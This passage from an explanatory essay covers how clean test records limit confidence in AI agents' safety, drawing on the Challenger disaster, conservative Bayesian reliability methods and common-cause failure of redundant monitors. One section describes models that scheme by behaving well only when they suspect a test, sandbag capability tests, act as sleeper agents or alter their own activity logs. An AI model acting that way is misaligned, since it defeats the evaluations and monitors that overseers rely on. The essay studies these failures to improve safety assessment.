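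Before the agent starts work, an assessor considers three possibilities. She gives a 90 percent probability to the agent having no flaw of this kind. She gives 5 percent to a flaw that causes a deletion in one episode out of 1,000, and the other 5 percent to a dormant flaw, which causes no deletions at all on the company's present servers. The probability of 10,000 clean episodes is 1 if there is no flaw, about one in 22,000 if the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, and 1 again if the flaw is dormant. Her posterior for the dormant flaw is therefore

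0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05 × 0.999^10,000 + 0.05) = 0.053.

| Clean episodes | No flaw | Flaw that fails once in 1,000 episodes | Dormant flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 0.0002% | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 94.7% | effectively 0 | 5.3% |

The record of a million episodes almost rules out the middle hypothesis. The other two hypotheses share the 5 percent probability it lost, so a dormant flaw is now slightly more probable than before. The likelihood ratio between those two is exactly 1, so the odds between them are still 18 to 1 against a dormant flaw.

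The floor of 5.3 percent comes entirely from the prior. If the assessor had started with a 1 percent probability for the dormant flaw and kept 5 percent for the visible one, she would have ended at 1.1 percent for the dormant flaw. If she had started with 20 percent for the dormant flaw, she would have ended at 21 percent. A critic can fairly object that the 5 percent is made up, but can't use the record to support a different number.

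Now the company sells the agent to a customer with a mirrored folder in one job out of 100, and a flawed agent deletes the folder every time. The expected failure rate is 0.053 × 0.01, or about 5 in 10,000. If the company had first extended its clean record to a million episodes, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3 in a million, about 175 times lower, but that bound would cover only the company's own servers.

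The expected rate is an average of two very different cases. There is a 94.7 percent chance that the customer never loses a folder this way, and a 5.3 percent chance of about 100 deletions in the first 10,000 jobs. A little experience in the new setting is therefore very informative. After 300 clean jobs on the customer's servers, the probability of the flaw falls from 5.3 to 0.3 percent, a reduction that the million episodes at home could not achieve.

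### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Many triggers are rare in testing but not absent. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what a tester can learn in this case from a model's outputs alone. Let ε be the probability that a test contains the trigger and δ the probability that an episode in real use does. Let L be the extra harm the flaw causes when the trigger occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe model and a flawed one give the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent.

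With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m tests contains the trigger, and then nothing in the results can distinguish the two models. The tester must still settle on one estimate of the risk in use, although the true risks of the two models differ by at least δL. Srivastava proves that, whatever method she uses, her average error on one of the two models will be at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

More tests help only by lowering the second factor. If ε is 0.001, the trigger first appears after 1,000 tests on average, and the tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. This is the rule of three applied to the trigger instead of the failure. If ε is zero, the second factor equals 1 for every m, so the number of tests has no effect. With the customer's figures (δ of 0.01, L of 1), the guaranteed error then stays at 0.0025, or one failure in 400 episodes.

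Srivastava gives two practical examples, neither of which involves malice. In one, engineers test a self-driving car on data with little snow, but the buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. In the other, developers test a language model on prompts with hardly any toxic language, but some of its users write almost entirely in toxic language.

Srivastava shows that choosing each test in light of the earlier answers can fail too. If the triggers are scattered over the possible inputs without a pattern, each new test has the same probability ε of hitting one, however the tester picks it. But snow and mirrored folders do have a pattern, and an engineer can guess at them by thinking about where the agent will work. Srivastava's proofs concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, and the paper acknowledges that they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such flaws.

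### Counting conditions instead of episodes

Suppose the trigger is a fixed feature of some server set-ups, present in 1 percent of those the agent might meet. The company draws 50 set-ups at random and runs 20,000 episodes on each, a million in all. The probability that none of the 50 has the trigger is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. If the first episode on a set-up doesn't expose this flaw, the other 19,999 won't either, so for this purpose the company has run 50 trials, which is the number the clustering formula gives when ρ is 1.

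In the next table, the total stays at a million clean episodes and only the number of set-ups changes. The last column is calculated from the assessor's starting probabilities of 5 percent for a flaw of this type and 90 percent for no flaw.

| Set-ups, drawn independently | Episodes on each | Chance that the record misses the flaw | Probability of the flaw after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
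| 10 | 100,000 | 90% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 61% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 37% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 3,333 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.0002% |

So the floor of 5.3 percent holds only while the agent stays in conditions it has already met. Testing it in new conditions can lower the floor with relatively few episodes. A company that ran ten episodes on each of 300 set-ups, 3,000 in total, would learn far more about this flaw than from a million episodes on 50 set-ups.

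Ten repetitions may be too few if the trigger is present only some of the time within a set-up, for example if the agent fails only during the monthly backup. More repetition helps until each set-up has passed through its ordinary range of states, and adds little after that.

The set-ups must be independent draws from those the agent will later meet, which is harder to achieve. Fifty customers in one industry who bought their servers from the same supplier may provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. The company also has to know which features to vary. If a server has 20 settings that can each be on or off, there are more than a million combinations. Suppose each setting is equally likely to be on or off. A flaw that needs three particular settings will then go untriggered in 50 random set-ups about one time in 800, but a flaw that needs ten will go untriggered 95 percent of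 the time. Nobody can try every combination, so the company eventually has to use what it knows about how the agent works to argue that most of them make no difference.

### The space shuttle Challenger

By January 1986 the American space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, Challenger broke apart soon after launch and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket, where rubber O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas. Rubber hardens in the cold, and a hard ring takes longer to press into the gap it should seal. The forecast for the morning of the launch was 31°F, and on the coldest earlier flight the joints had been at 53°F.

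Even as a plain count, 24 safe returns were weak evidence. The exact 95 percent upper bound on the loss rate is 11.7 percent, or about one flight in nine. Those flights had also launched in warmer weather than the flight NASA was about to launch.

Ground tests hadn't covered the conditions missing from the flight record. According to the Commission, a NASA review committee recommended in 1980 that engineers fire full-scale motors with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests it had already done or scheduled were enough. Engineers also fired the test motors horizontally, though a shuttle's boosters stand upright.

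Unlike the mirrored folders, the shuttle did not have a clean record. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all, but after the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that it had burned 0.053 inches into one of them. By the time of the accident, they had found heat damage in this type of joint on seven flights. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to relax the standard for the next flight.

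The managers based their argument on a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut away, more than twice the worst damage seen in a joint of this type. But in April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, although the latest analysis had put the maximum at 0.070. NASA blamed the procedure for checking for leaks and formally barred further launches until it had dealt with the problem, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

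On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who published a statistical reanalysis in 1989, describe the discussion in an introduction reprinted by Cherry in *Challenger*. The participants had a plot of the seven damaged flights against temperature. The points formed a rough U, with damage on both cool and warm days, and they concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out every flight without damage because they believed those flights carried no information about the effect of temperature.

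The Commission put those flights back into the analysis. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F and above, and on all four flights at 63°F and below. The 20 include one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so the reanalysis used 23 flights. If temperature had no effect on damage, the chance that the four coldest of those 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 250. The 16 undamaged flights were informative because someone had recorded the temperature for each one, so they could be used as more than a count of successes.

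Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted curves for how the probability of damage changes with temperature, then estimated the chance that damage would lead to disaster. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at no less than 13 percent at 31°F and at least about 2 percent at 60°F. If every flight carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would be 62 percent, so the shuttle's record is unsurprising even if the joint was dangerous from the start.

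The estimate for 31°F extends a curve 22 degrees beyond the data, and the true risk could have been quite different. But the decision to launch also relied on extrapolation. Some participants had recommended waiting until the temperature was above 53°F, a rule that needed no statistical model because it stayed within the conditions already flown. Thiokol's first written recommendation was the same, but the Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about it.

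An AI developer would be lucky to get a warning like NASA's scorched rings. If an agent has never deleted a protected folder but has tried several times and been stopped by a password, its developer has such a warning. The agent that cannot recognise mirrored folders gives no warning while it runs on servers without mirrored folders.

### A system that chooses when to misbehave

Cold weather arrives whether or not anyone is running a test, but for an AI system with aims of its own, the trigger could be judging that nobody will catch it. Researchers call an AI system *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would have reason to behave well whenever it thought it was being tested. Varying the servers would then lose much of its value, because 1,000 different set-ups that all look like tests amount to one condition.

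Kaur gives this worry a mathematical form. Suppose that a model, once it infers that it is under test, adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. Whether the model is safe (S) influences which policy it adopts (π), and the policy alone determines the results of the tests (X₁ to Xₙ). In such a chain the results can carry information about S only by way of π. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

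I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ I(S; π),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The right-hand side doesn't contain n. The tester can at most find out exactly which policy the model adopted, and after that further tests only show her the same policy again.

Suppose that a safe model always behaves well in tests, and that an unsafe one has probability q of following a policy of behaving well in every test. However many tests the tester runs, a clean record is at least q times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If she starts with a 5 percent probability that the model is unsafe, and q is 0.9, a clean record can never lower that probability below 4.5 percent. If q is 0.5, the limit is 2.6 percent, and if q is 0.1, it is 0.5 percent.

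The same problem weakens the evidence from red-team campaigns. Kaur's skilled campaign has a success rate of 90 percent against unsafe models and 10 percent against acceptable ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Testers have to measure the rate for unsafe models on a reference model they know to be unsafe. Kaur warns that the measured rate will be too high for a target that behaves differently when it suspects a test. If the target recognises half of all such campaigns and shows no unsafe behaviour in them, the success rate against it falls to 45 percent, and a failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

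Kaur calls the bottleneck a likely obstacle to cleverer testing, but grants that it doesn't by itself prove that no method could do better. The argument depends heavily on the premise of a single policy. A model might instead judge each episode separately and make mistakes. If it mistook one test in 1,000 for real use, independently of the others, and misbehaved each time, then 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose it. But if one cue gives away every test, perhaps a style of file name that only testers use, the model's judgements will be right or wrong together and the extra tests will add little. Researchers can measure how often models recognise tests, but the average rate doesn't show whether the mistakes are independent.

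The inequality also applies only to evidence that passes through the policy. Inspecting the model's weights, for example, might reveal something about S that its behaviour does not.

### Testing for the ability to hold back

To follow a policy of restraint, a model must work out that someone with opposing aims has power over it, see that playing along would serve its own aims better, and play along without giving itself away. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, proposed that developers test for these abilities directly. A tester gives the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, then checks whether it can reason its way to a deceptive strategy and carry it out. If it can't do so even then, the developer has grounds to think that its good behaviour elsewhere is not strategic. Such a result lowers q in the calculation above,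 so a clean record regains some of its value as evidence.

However, a model might also *sandbag* the capability tests, meaning that it deliberately does badly on them. Balesni and colleagues point out that it would be circular for a developer to reply that the model lacks the ability to sandbag if the test is meant to measure the abilities that sandbagging requires.

They suggest reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to underperform, which works only if the model can't reason strategically in disguised language or without writing anything down. They also suggest training the model on examples of good performance at nearly identical tasks, after which a capable model should find it hard to keep failing. This works only if the examples are at least as good as what the model could do unaided and the model can't resist the training.

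Developers can also test a series of models at small, regular steps in general capability. Early models would be too weak to hide what they could do, so if a later, larger model suddenly stopped improving on the dangerous tasks, testers would have reason to suspect it of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The method assumes that no model goes from being unable to sandbag to being good at it within a single step, but some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew.

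Even if a developer soundly shows that a model cannot scheme, the model may still have flaws that require no strategy. Balesni and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to act as a "sleeper agent". A model trained that way can carry out a harmful plan that it could not have devised. The agent that deletes mirrored folders doesn't need to deceive anyone. The developer therefore still has to ask which conditions the record covered.

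Current evidence on strategic restraint is mixed. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation group METR, judges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. AI systems that hacked outside companies in recent incidents left plenty of traces in their reasoning and in computer logs. This supports a weaker version of the reply, that models can pursue unwanted goals but cannot yet do so unnoticed. However, the sample is biased because it would not include a well-hidden incident.

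Rein also recommends treating the systems that record an agent's activity as critical to security, since an agent that can alter its own logs can make them unreliable. If the maintenance agent has write access to the log of deletions, its record of 10,000 clean episodes rests partly on a log it could have altered. Monitors may also become less able to catch misbehaviour. In tests of new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make misbehaviour catchable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A developer who relies on a model's inability to hide misbehaviour would therefore have to demonstrate that inability again for each new model.

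## When more clean tests can lower confidence

An assessor can start with sensible beliefs, watch a system pass test after test, and rationally end up less confident in its safety than when she started. This differs from the case of a dormant flaw, which limits how far clean tests can raise her confidence but doesn't cause them to lower it. The result comes from research on safety-critical software, specifically from a method for working with incomplete priors, since assessors seldom know enough to state a complete one.

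### Reporting the worst posterior

In the early 1990s British regulators were licensing a new nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, which relied on software to shut it down in an emergency. The original requirement was that the software fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant's wider safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that people at the time seemed to be arguing that, since they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. The paper examines whether such an argument is ever valid.

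Their method is now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, for example that she is 99 percent sure the failure rate is below some value y. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. She reports the least favourable result that any of them gives after updating on the record. Anyone who shares her stated beliefs must be at least that confident, whatever else they think.

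Suppose her only belief is that the rate exceeds y with probability d. The least favourable prior puts the whole of the remaining 1 − d on y itself, which is the worst value her belief allows, and puts d on a system that always fails. The probability that the next run fails is then

y(1 − d) + d.

If y is one in 10,000, this equals one in 1,000 only if d is 0.0009. The Sizewell argument therefore required 99.91 percent confidence in the stronger claim, and "fairly confident" would not have been enough.

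Clean runs quickly lower the failure probability that an expert can claim. A system that always fails can't pass even once, so the least favourable prior has to move the doubt to a rate high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have passed the tests. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000. Before any tests, she can claim only that the next run has at most a 1.05 percent chance of failing. After 50 clean runs, she can lower that limit to 5.73 in 10,000. But she can never get it below 5 in 10,000, because the least favourable prior puts no probability on rates lower than that.

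Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too harsh, so they add a second belief, a probability that the system has no faults at all. An engineer who has seen a very simple design and a formal proof of its correctness may find that probability easier to defend than an opinion about failure rates of one in a million.

All of this still assumes that the runs are independent, that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

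### Linking each run to the last

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt the first of these assumptions without having to reject it. They use a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknown numbers. One is x, the probability that a run fails. The other is λ, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. The correlation between successive runs is

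r = (λ − x)/(1 − x).

If λ equals x, the runs are independent, so a failure doesn't change the chance of another. If λ is greater than x, the correlation is positive and failures come in bursts, with long stretches of success between them. If λ is less than x, the correlation is negative and a success is especially likely after a failure.

The long stretches of success matter most for a clean record. For the overall rate to stay at x while failures bunch together, a failure must be less likely after a success, and its probability there works out at (1 − r)x. The probability of n clean runs is therefore

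(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x]^(n − 1).

For the maintenance agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives the following.

| Correlation r | Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 0.012% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 90.0% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% |

A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters here because each run depends directly only on its neighbours. The same correlation gave the agent a 48 percent chance of a clean record in the example with 20 templates, where each run was correlated with 499 others. The Klotz model behaves like a shared cause only when r is close to 1. When r is exactly 1, the whole record is a single trial in which either every run fails, with probability x, or every run passes.

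### A record that is too good

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) considers an assessor who needs a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 (the required bound, b). The developers aimed for one in 100,000 (ε), and she is 75 percent sure that they achieved it (her prior confidence, θ). She also assigns a probability φ to the runs being positively correlated.

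For a clean record, the least favourable prior amounts to three possible systems. The good one has probability θ, fails at exactly the rate ε, and has independent runs. One bad system fails at just over the rate b and also has independent runs. The other bad system has probability φ, fails at just over b, and has perfectly correlated runs. (Negative correlation makes almost no difference when there are no failures, so it can be left out.) After n clean runs her confidence that the rate is within the bound is

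θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

The last term in the denominator doesn't contain n. The table works out the formula for three values of φ.

| Clean runs | Confidence if φ = 0 | Confidence if φ = 0.01 | Confidence if φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| 25,000 | 97% | 95% | 84% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 73% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
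| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Confidence rises at first because the clean runs rule out the bad system with independent runs. With φ at 0.1, the assessor's confidence peaks at about 84 percent, then falls back to its starting level after some 92,000 clean runs. By then the record has become evidence against the good system, the best one she allowed for. At one failure in 100,000, that system should fail about ten times in a million runs, and the chance that it never does is one in 22,000. The perfectly correlated system has a 99.99 percent chance of a clean record of any length, so a million clean runs strongly favour it over the good system.

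Salako and Zhao give two ordinary reasons why someone might believe that successes are perfectly correlated. The tests may all be unrepresentatively easy, perhaps because the procedure that generates them never produces the inputs on which the system fails. Or the mechanism that marks each run right or wrong may be faulty, so that failures go unrecorded. Either problem could affect the maintenance agent's record. Its 10,000 jobs included no mirrored folders, and if the agent can write to the deletion log, some deletions may be missing from it.

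Confidence can also fall when an assessor spreads probability over lower rates instead of putting all 75 percent on exactly one in 100,000. A real assessor would spread some of it this way, and the lower rates would stay plausible after more clean tests. In the first paper, Salako and Zhao give three assessors complete, smooth priors for x, under which they start out 60, 63 and 83 percent sure of the bound. Each assessor gives 5 percent probability to positive correlation and 5 percent to negative. In all three cases, worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls. Salako and Zhao prove that it tends to zero whenever φ is above zero, however small, and to certainty when φ is zero. A smooth prior gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so a long enough clean record is improbable at any particular rate the assessor had in mind.

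### Systems that might be perfect

The fall disappears if the system could be free of faults. Salako and Zhao apply this to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which may be simple enough for an assessor to give a serious probability to perfection. A perfect system is certain to produce a clean record, so the record can never count against it. As n grows, worst-case confidence in the bound rises towards

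θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ),

where θ is now the prior probability of perfection. With θ at 0.7, φ at 0.1 and b at one in 10,000, the limit is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.09999), or 87.5 percent.

The remaining 12.5 percent is the probability that the system is perfectly correlated. As with a dormant flaw, clean runs don't change the odds between the two possibilities, which stay at 7 to 1 in favour of a perfect system. If she lowers φ to 0.01, the limit on her confidence rises to 98.6 percent. If she raises it to 0.3, which is all the probability she doesn't give to a perfect system, her confidence stays at 70 percent however many clean runs she sees.

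This way out is hard to use for AI systems. Salako and Zhao themselves don't extend it to self-driving cars, whose software depends on imperfect machine learning and does a complicated job. An assessor might still defend a narrower claim, for instance that an agent without the credentials to delete anything will never delete anything. The evidence for such a claim would come mostly from how the permissions are designed and hardly at all from the number of clean runs.

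### Why a failure can help

For self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao treat each mile as a run and a fatal crash as a failure. The bound is one fatal crash in 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers, and the developers' goal is a rate a hundred times lower. Since perfection is out of reach, the assessor also sets a floor of one in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate any car could achieve.

As before, worst-case confidence eventually falls if the car never crashes, but in Salako and Zhao's plots it climbs towards certainty if there are a few crashes. Each crash adds a great many miles to the distance needed to reach a given level of confidence, and crashes on consecutive miles add more than isolated ones. But over a long enough distance, worst-case confidence can be higher for a car that has crashed than for one that never has.

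Suppose that the assessor in the earlier three-system example sees exactly one failure in 100,000 runs. A good system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of producing that record, the same as its chance of producing a clean one. The perfectly correlated system can't produce it, because its runs either all pass or all fail. With φ at 0.1, her confidence in the bound is therefore over 99.9 percent, compared with 73 percent after 100,000 clean runs. A bad system with weaker correlation could produce a single failure, but the chance is at most 5 percent, at a correlation of about 0.8. If that system replaces the perfectly correlated one, her confidence is still 98 percent.

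A very long clean record can lower an assessor's confidence only if some other record would raise it, because her posterior, averaged over all possible test results, must equal her prior. The obvious candidate is a record with a few scattered failures, which would show that the tests can reach difficult cases and that the detector works.

A failure doesn't always help, though. If the assessor thinks positive correlation is at least as probable as the developers having met their goal, one isolated failure drives worst-case confidence to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. This is because her whole belief in a good system might have rested on its results being perfectly correlated, which the failure rules out. Consecutive failures have the same effect on someone with an equally strong belief in negative correlation. Salako and Zhao advise such assessors to find better evidence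 before they start testing, because the tests cannot help them.

### How much the worst case proves

The result is a guarantee about the least favourable prior, which gives perfect correlation only to systems that miss the bound. That is peculiar, because good systems can also have easy tests or a broken detector. If the assessor with φ at 0.1 instead thinks perfect correlation is equally likely in good and bad systems, her confidence climbs to about 95 percent and then sinks back towards the 75 percent she started with. Very long clean records still lose their value, but they don't become evidence of danger. Her confidence collapses fully only if she can't rule out that the shared cause is associated with bad systems. That worry is sometimes reasonable, since developers who skimp on safety may well skimp on their tests too.

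How far confidence falls also depends on whether the assessor allows for correlations very close to 1. With a goal of one in 100,000 and a bound of one in 10,000, her confidence keeps rising toward certainty if she can rule out correlations of 0.9 or more. If she can rule out those above 0.8, then with φ at 0.1 her worst-case confidence after 100,000 clean runs is 95 percent instead of 73. Real systems probably don't have run-to-run correlations as high as 0.9 when failures come in bursts, such as those from a corrupted memory that persists for a few runs. But a blind spot in the test generator or a hole in the log lasts as long as the record does, and no ordinary measurement of how failures cluster can put an upper limit on the resulting correlation.

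Taken literally, a perfectly correlated system that has passed once will go on passing. After a million clean runs, the assessor with φ at 0.1 therefore puts the chance that the next run fails at about one in 300 million, even though she has almost no confidence that x is within the bound. This is because x describes a fresh start, when nobody yet knows whether the system will pass everything or fail everything. A company that keeps the agent on the same servers, doing the same jobs, can take comfort from the low chance of failure on the next run, but one about to release the agent to new customers is starting afresh and should care about the confidence in x. Neither number helps if the log is broken, since the failures are then already happening. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that other measures, such as the probability of a failure-free future, may respond differently to doubts about independence.

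The Klotz model has further limits, most of which its users list themselves. It links each run directly only to the one before, so it can't represent failures that recur every month or depend on something many runs back. It keeps λ fixed throughout a system's life, so it can't account for software updates that add or remove faults. It also doesn't distinguish trivial failures from disastrous ones. Salako and Zhao present it as the simplest model that includes independence as a special case, and recommend that assessors who doubt it repeat the analysis with a richer model. That is a fair defence of using the model to check the assumption of independence, but not of treating it as a realistic account of how AI agents fail.

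### When independence does little harm

Assuming independence makes little difference when the record is short. In the table above, the columns for φ = 0 and φ = 0.01 differ by no more than two points up to 25,000 clean runs. Salako and Zhao find that this agreement lasts longer for assessors who started out more confident. They also find that belief in negative correlation, however strong, has no noticeable effect when there are no failures. A system whose failures alternate with successes would soon have failed, so the clean runs already rule out that possibility.

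Doubting independence isn't always more cautious either. In one of the second paper's examples, an assessor who is very sceptical of independence is at first more confident in the bound than one who assumes it. She believes runs might be independent only if the system is very unreliable, and a few successes are enough to rule out such systems. She becomes the more cautious of the two only after tens of thousands of clean runs.

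For long records and demanding claims, the assumption that runs are independent can be badly wrong. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 clean runs of a system that can't be perfect and whose developers aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000. If the runs are independent, the assessor can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she gives a 0.35 percent probability to the runs being positively correlated, the 99 percent bound rises to one in ten, roughly 2,000 times higher. This happens because a system with failure rate x whose runs are perfectly correlated produces a clean record with probability 1 − x, so a clean record is hardly any evidence against it until x is very large.

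More runs of the same kind can't solve this, so the assessor needs evidence that bears directly on φ. Each explanation for correlated successes calls for a different kind of evidence. She can check whether the tests were too easy by comparing them with situations from real use, and whether the detector is faulty by testing it on known failures. If one run might affect the next through leftover files or memory, the testers can reset the system between runs. In the example with the 75 percent prior, cutting φ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises peak worst-case confidence from 84 to 97.5 percent and moves the peak from about 26,000 clean runs to about 55,000. Spending a day auditing the log could therefore be more useful than doing another million runs.

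### Later work

Later researchers have extended the method in two ways that matter for AI, though neither extension accounts for correlated runs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the lowest probability that the next m runs will all be clean when an assessor can say only how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges.

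Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 clean runs are enough for 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will be clean. A more cautious assessor might keep only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the rate is below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. That assessor needs 46,861 clean runs for the same confidence. The difference of about 42,000 runs comes from the uniform prior's assumption that probability is spread evenly within each range, which few people could defend.

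Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior of this sort is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The least favourable prior for a claim about the next 46 runs isn't the least favourable one for a claim about the failure rate, so a company can't work out one cautious number and reuse it for every purpose. The prior is the most pessimistic one consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, not a description of what she believes, and she can exclude it only by finding evidence for a further belief. She might use the record of an earlier model as that evidence, but she would have to show that the two models are alike in the relevant ways. Their solution also assumes that runs are independent, so it doesn't address the problem in the Klotz examples.

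*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to language models. The method also starts from a set of priors, but it reports the whole range of posteriors instead of only the worst. The experiments tested four models on programming and reading benchmarks, where the models had an 80 to 87 percent chance of getting the next task right. The models therefore failed often, so we can learn little from the experiments about how the method would handle a record with no failures.

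Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend treating whole tasks, each of which may take several prompts, as independent when every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. This assumption fails for agents that carry memory between tasks or whose tool use makes one task depend on another, so the researchers leave those agents to other models. The maintenance agent is one of them, because each job changes the servers it will work on next.

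Starting each task in a new session removes only the dependence carried over from earlier tasks. Ten thousand new sessions still use the same weights, and usually the same tests and log, so a flaw in any of these shared parts is present in every session.

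## Common-cause failure among redundant models and safeguards

A company that can't learn enough from the agent's own record can put safeguards between the agent and the data. Suppose two AI monitors read every deletion command before the server carries it out, and each monitor misses one wrongful deletion in 1,000. If the misses were independent, one wrongful deletion in a million would get past both. Multiplying the two rates is unsafe because a single cause can make both monitors miss the same deletion. Engineers call this common-cause failure and have had to estimate its probability for nuclear reactors and aircraft.

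### Failures that strike every channel

The simplest correction is the *beta-factor model*, which comes from nuclear risk analysis. There the redundant channels are pumps, valves and emergency generators. Let Q be the probability that one channel fails when needed. The model splits it into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers failures of that channel alone, and the second covers failures whose cause strikes every channel. Two channels can therefore fail together through separate bad luck or through a shared cause:

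probability that both fail ≈ [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ.

With Q at 0.001 and β at 0.1, independent misses contribute 0.0000008 to the joint miss rate and the shared cause contributes 0.0001. Both monitors therefore miss about one wrongful deletion in 10,000, a hundred times as many as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. A third monitor would hardly change this, because it reduces only the chance that independent misses coincide. Even a β of 0.01 makes joint misses 11 times as frequent as independence predicts. Multiplying the rates is roughly right only when β is well below Q, so as individual monitors become more reliable, a smaller β is enough to make the result inaccurate.

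Analysts estimate β by counting past failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the procedure in its risk assessment handbook. Plant operators report failures, and a national laboratory searches the reports for events with a shared cause. Suppose the records for pairs of pumps contain 100 failure events, and both pumps failed in ten of them. If technicians test the pumps in turn, β is 10/100, or 0.1.

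In larger groups, a cause may disable two components and spare a third, which the beta-factor model can't represent. The *alpha-factor model* gives each case its own number. If n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k of m components failed, then

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m).

For three components, any one of which is enough to keep the system going, the probability of losing all three is

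(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

The first term covers three separate failures, the second a shared failure of two components plus a separate failure of the third, and the third a single cause that disables all three. Suppose that of 100 events, 95 involved one component, four involved two and one involved all three. With Q still at 0.001, the alpha-factor model gives about 1 system failure in 100,000 demands. The beta-factor model, with β at 0.05, gives 5, because it assumes that every shared failure disables all three components. If the system needs two working components out of three, as a majority vote does, the beta-factor model underestimates the risk instead. It still gives about 5 failures in 100,000 demands, while the alpha-factor model gives about 7 because it includes shared failures of two components, which are now enough to disable the system.

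A company with two new AI monitors has no record of joint failures. It can borrow a value of β from other systems, but then it has to judge which systems are similar enough. Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty. They consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance, and the NRC cautions that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. In 1998 the Sequoyah nuclear plant had packing failures in both its motor-driven and its turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which had similar parts. Because data on such overlaps are so sparse, the NRC advises analysts to treat them as a source of uncertainty rather than model them explicitly.

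### Why separately built programs fail together

Computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, without contact, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs generally won't fail independently, even though the teams share no parts or maintenance crew.

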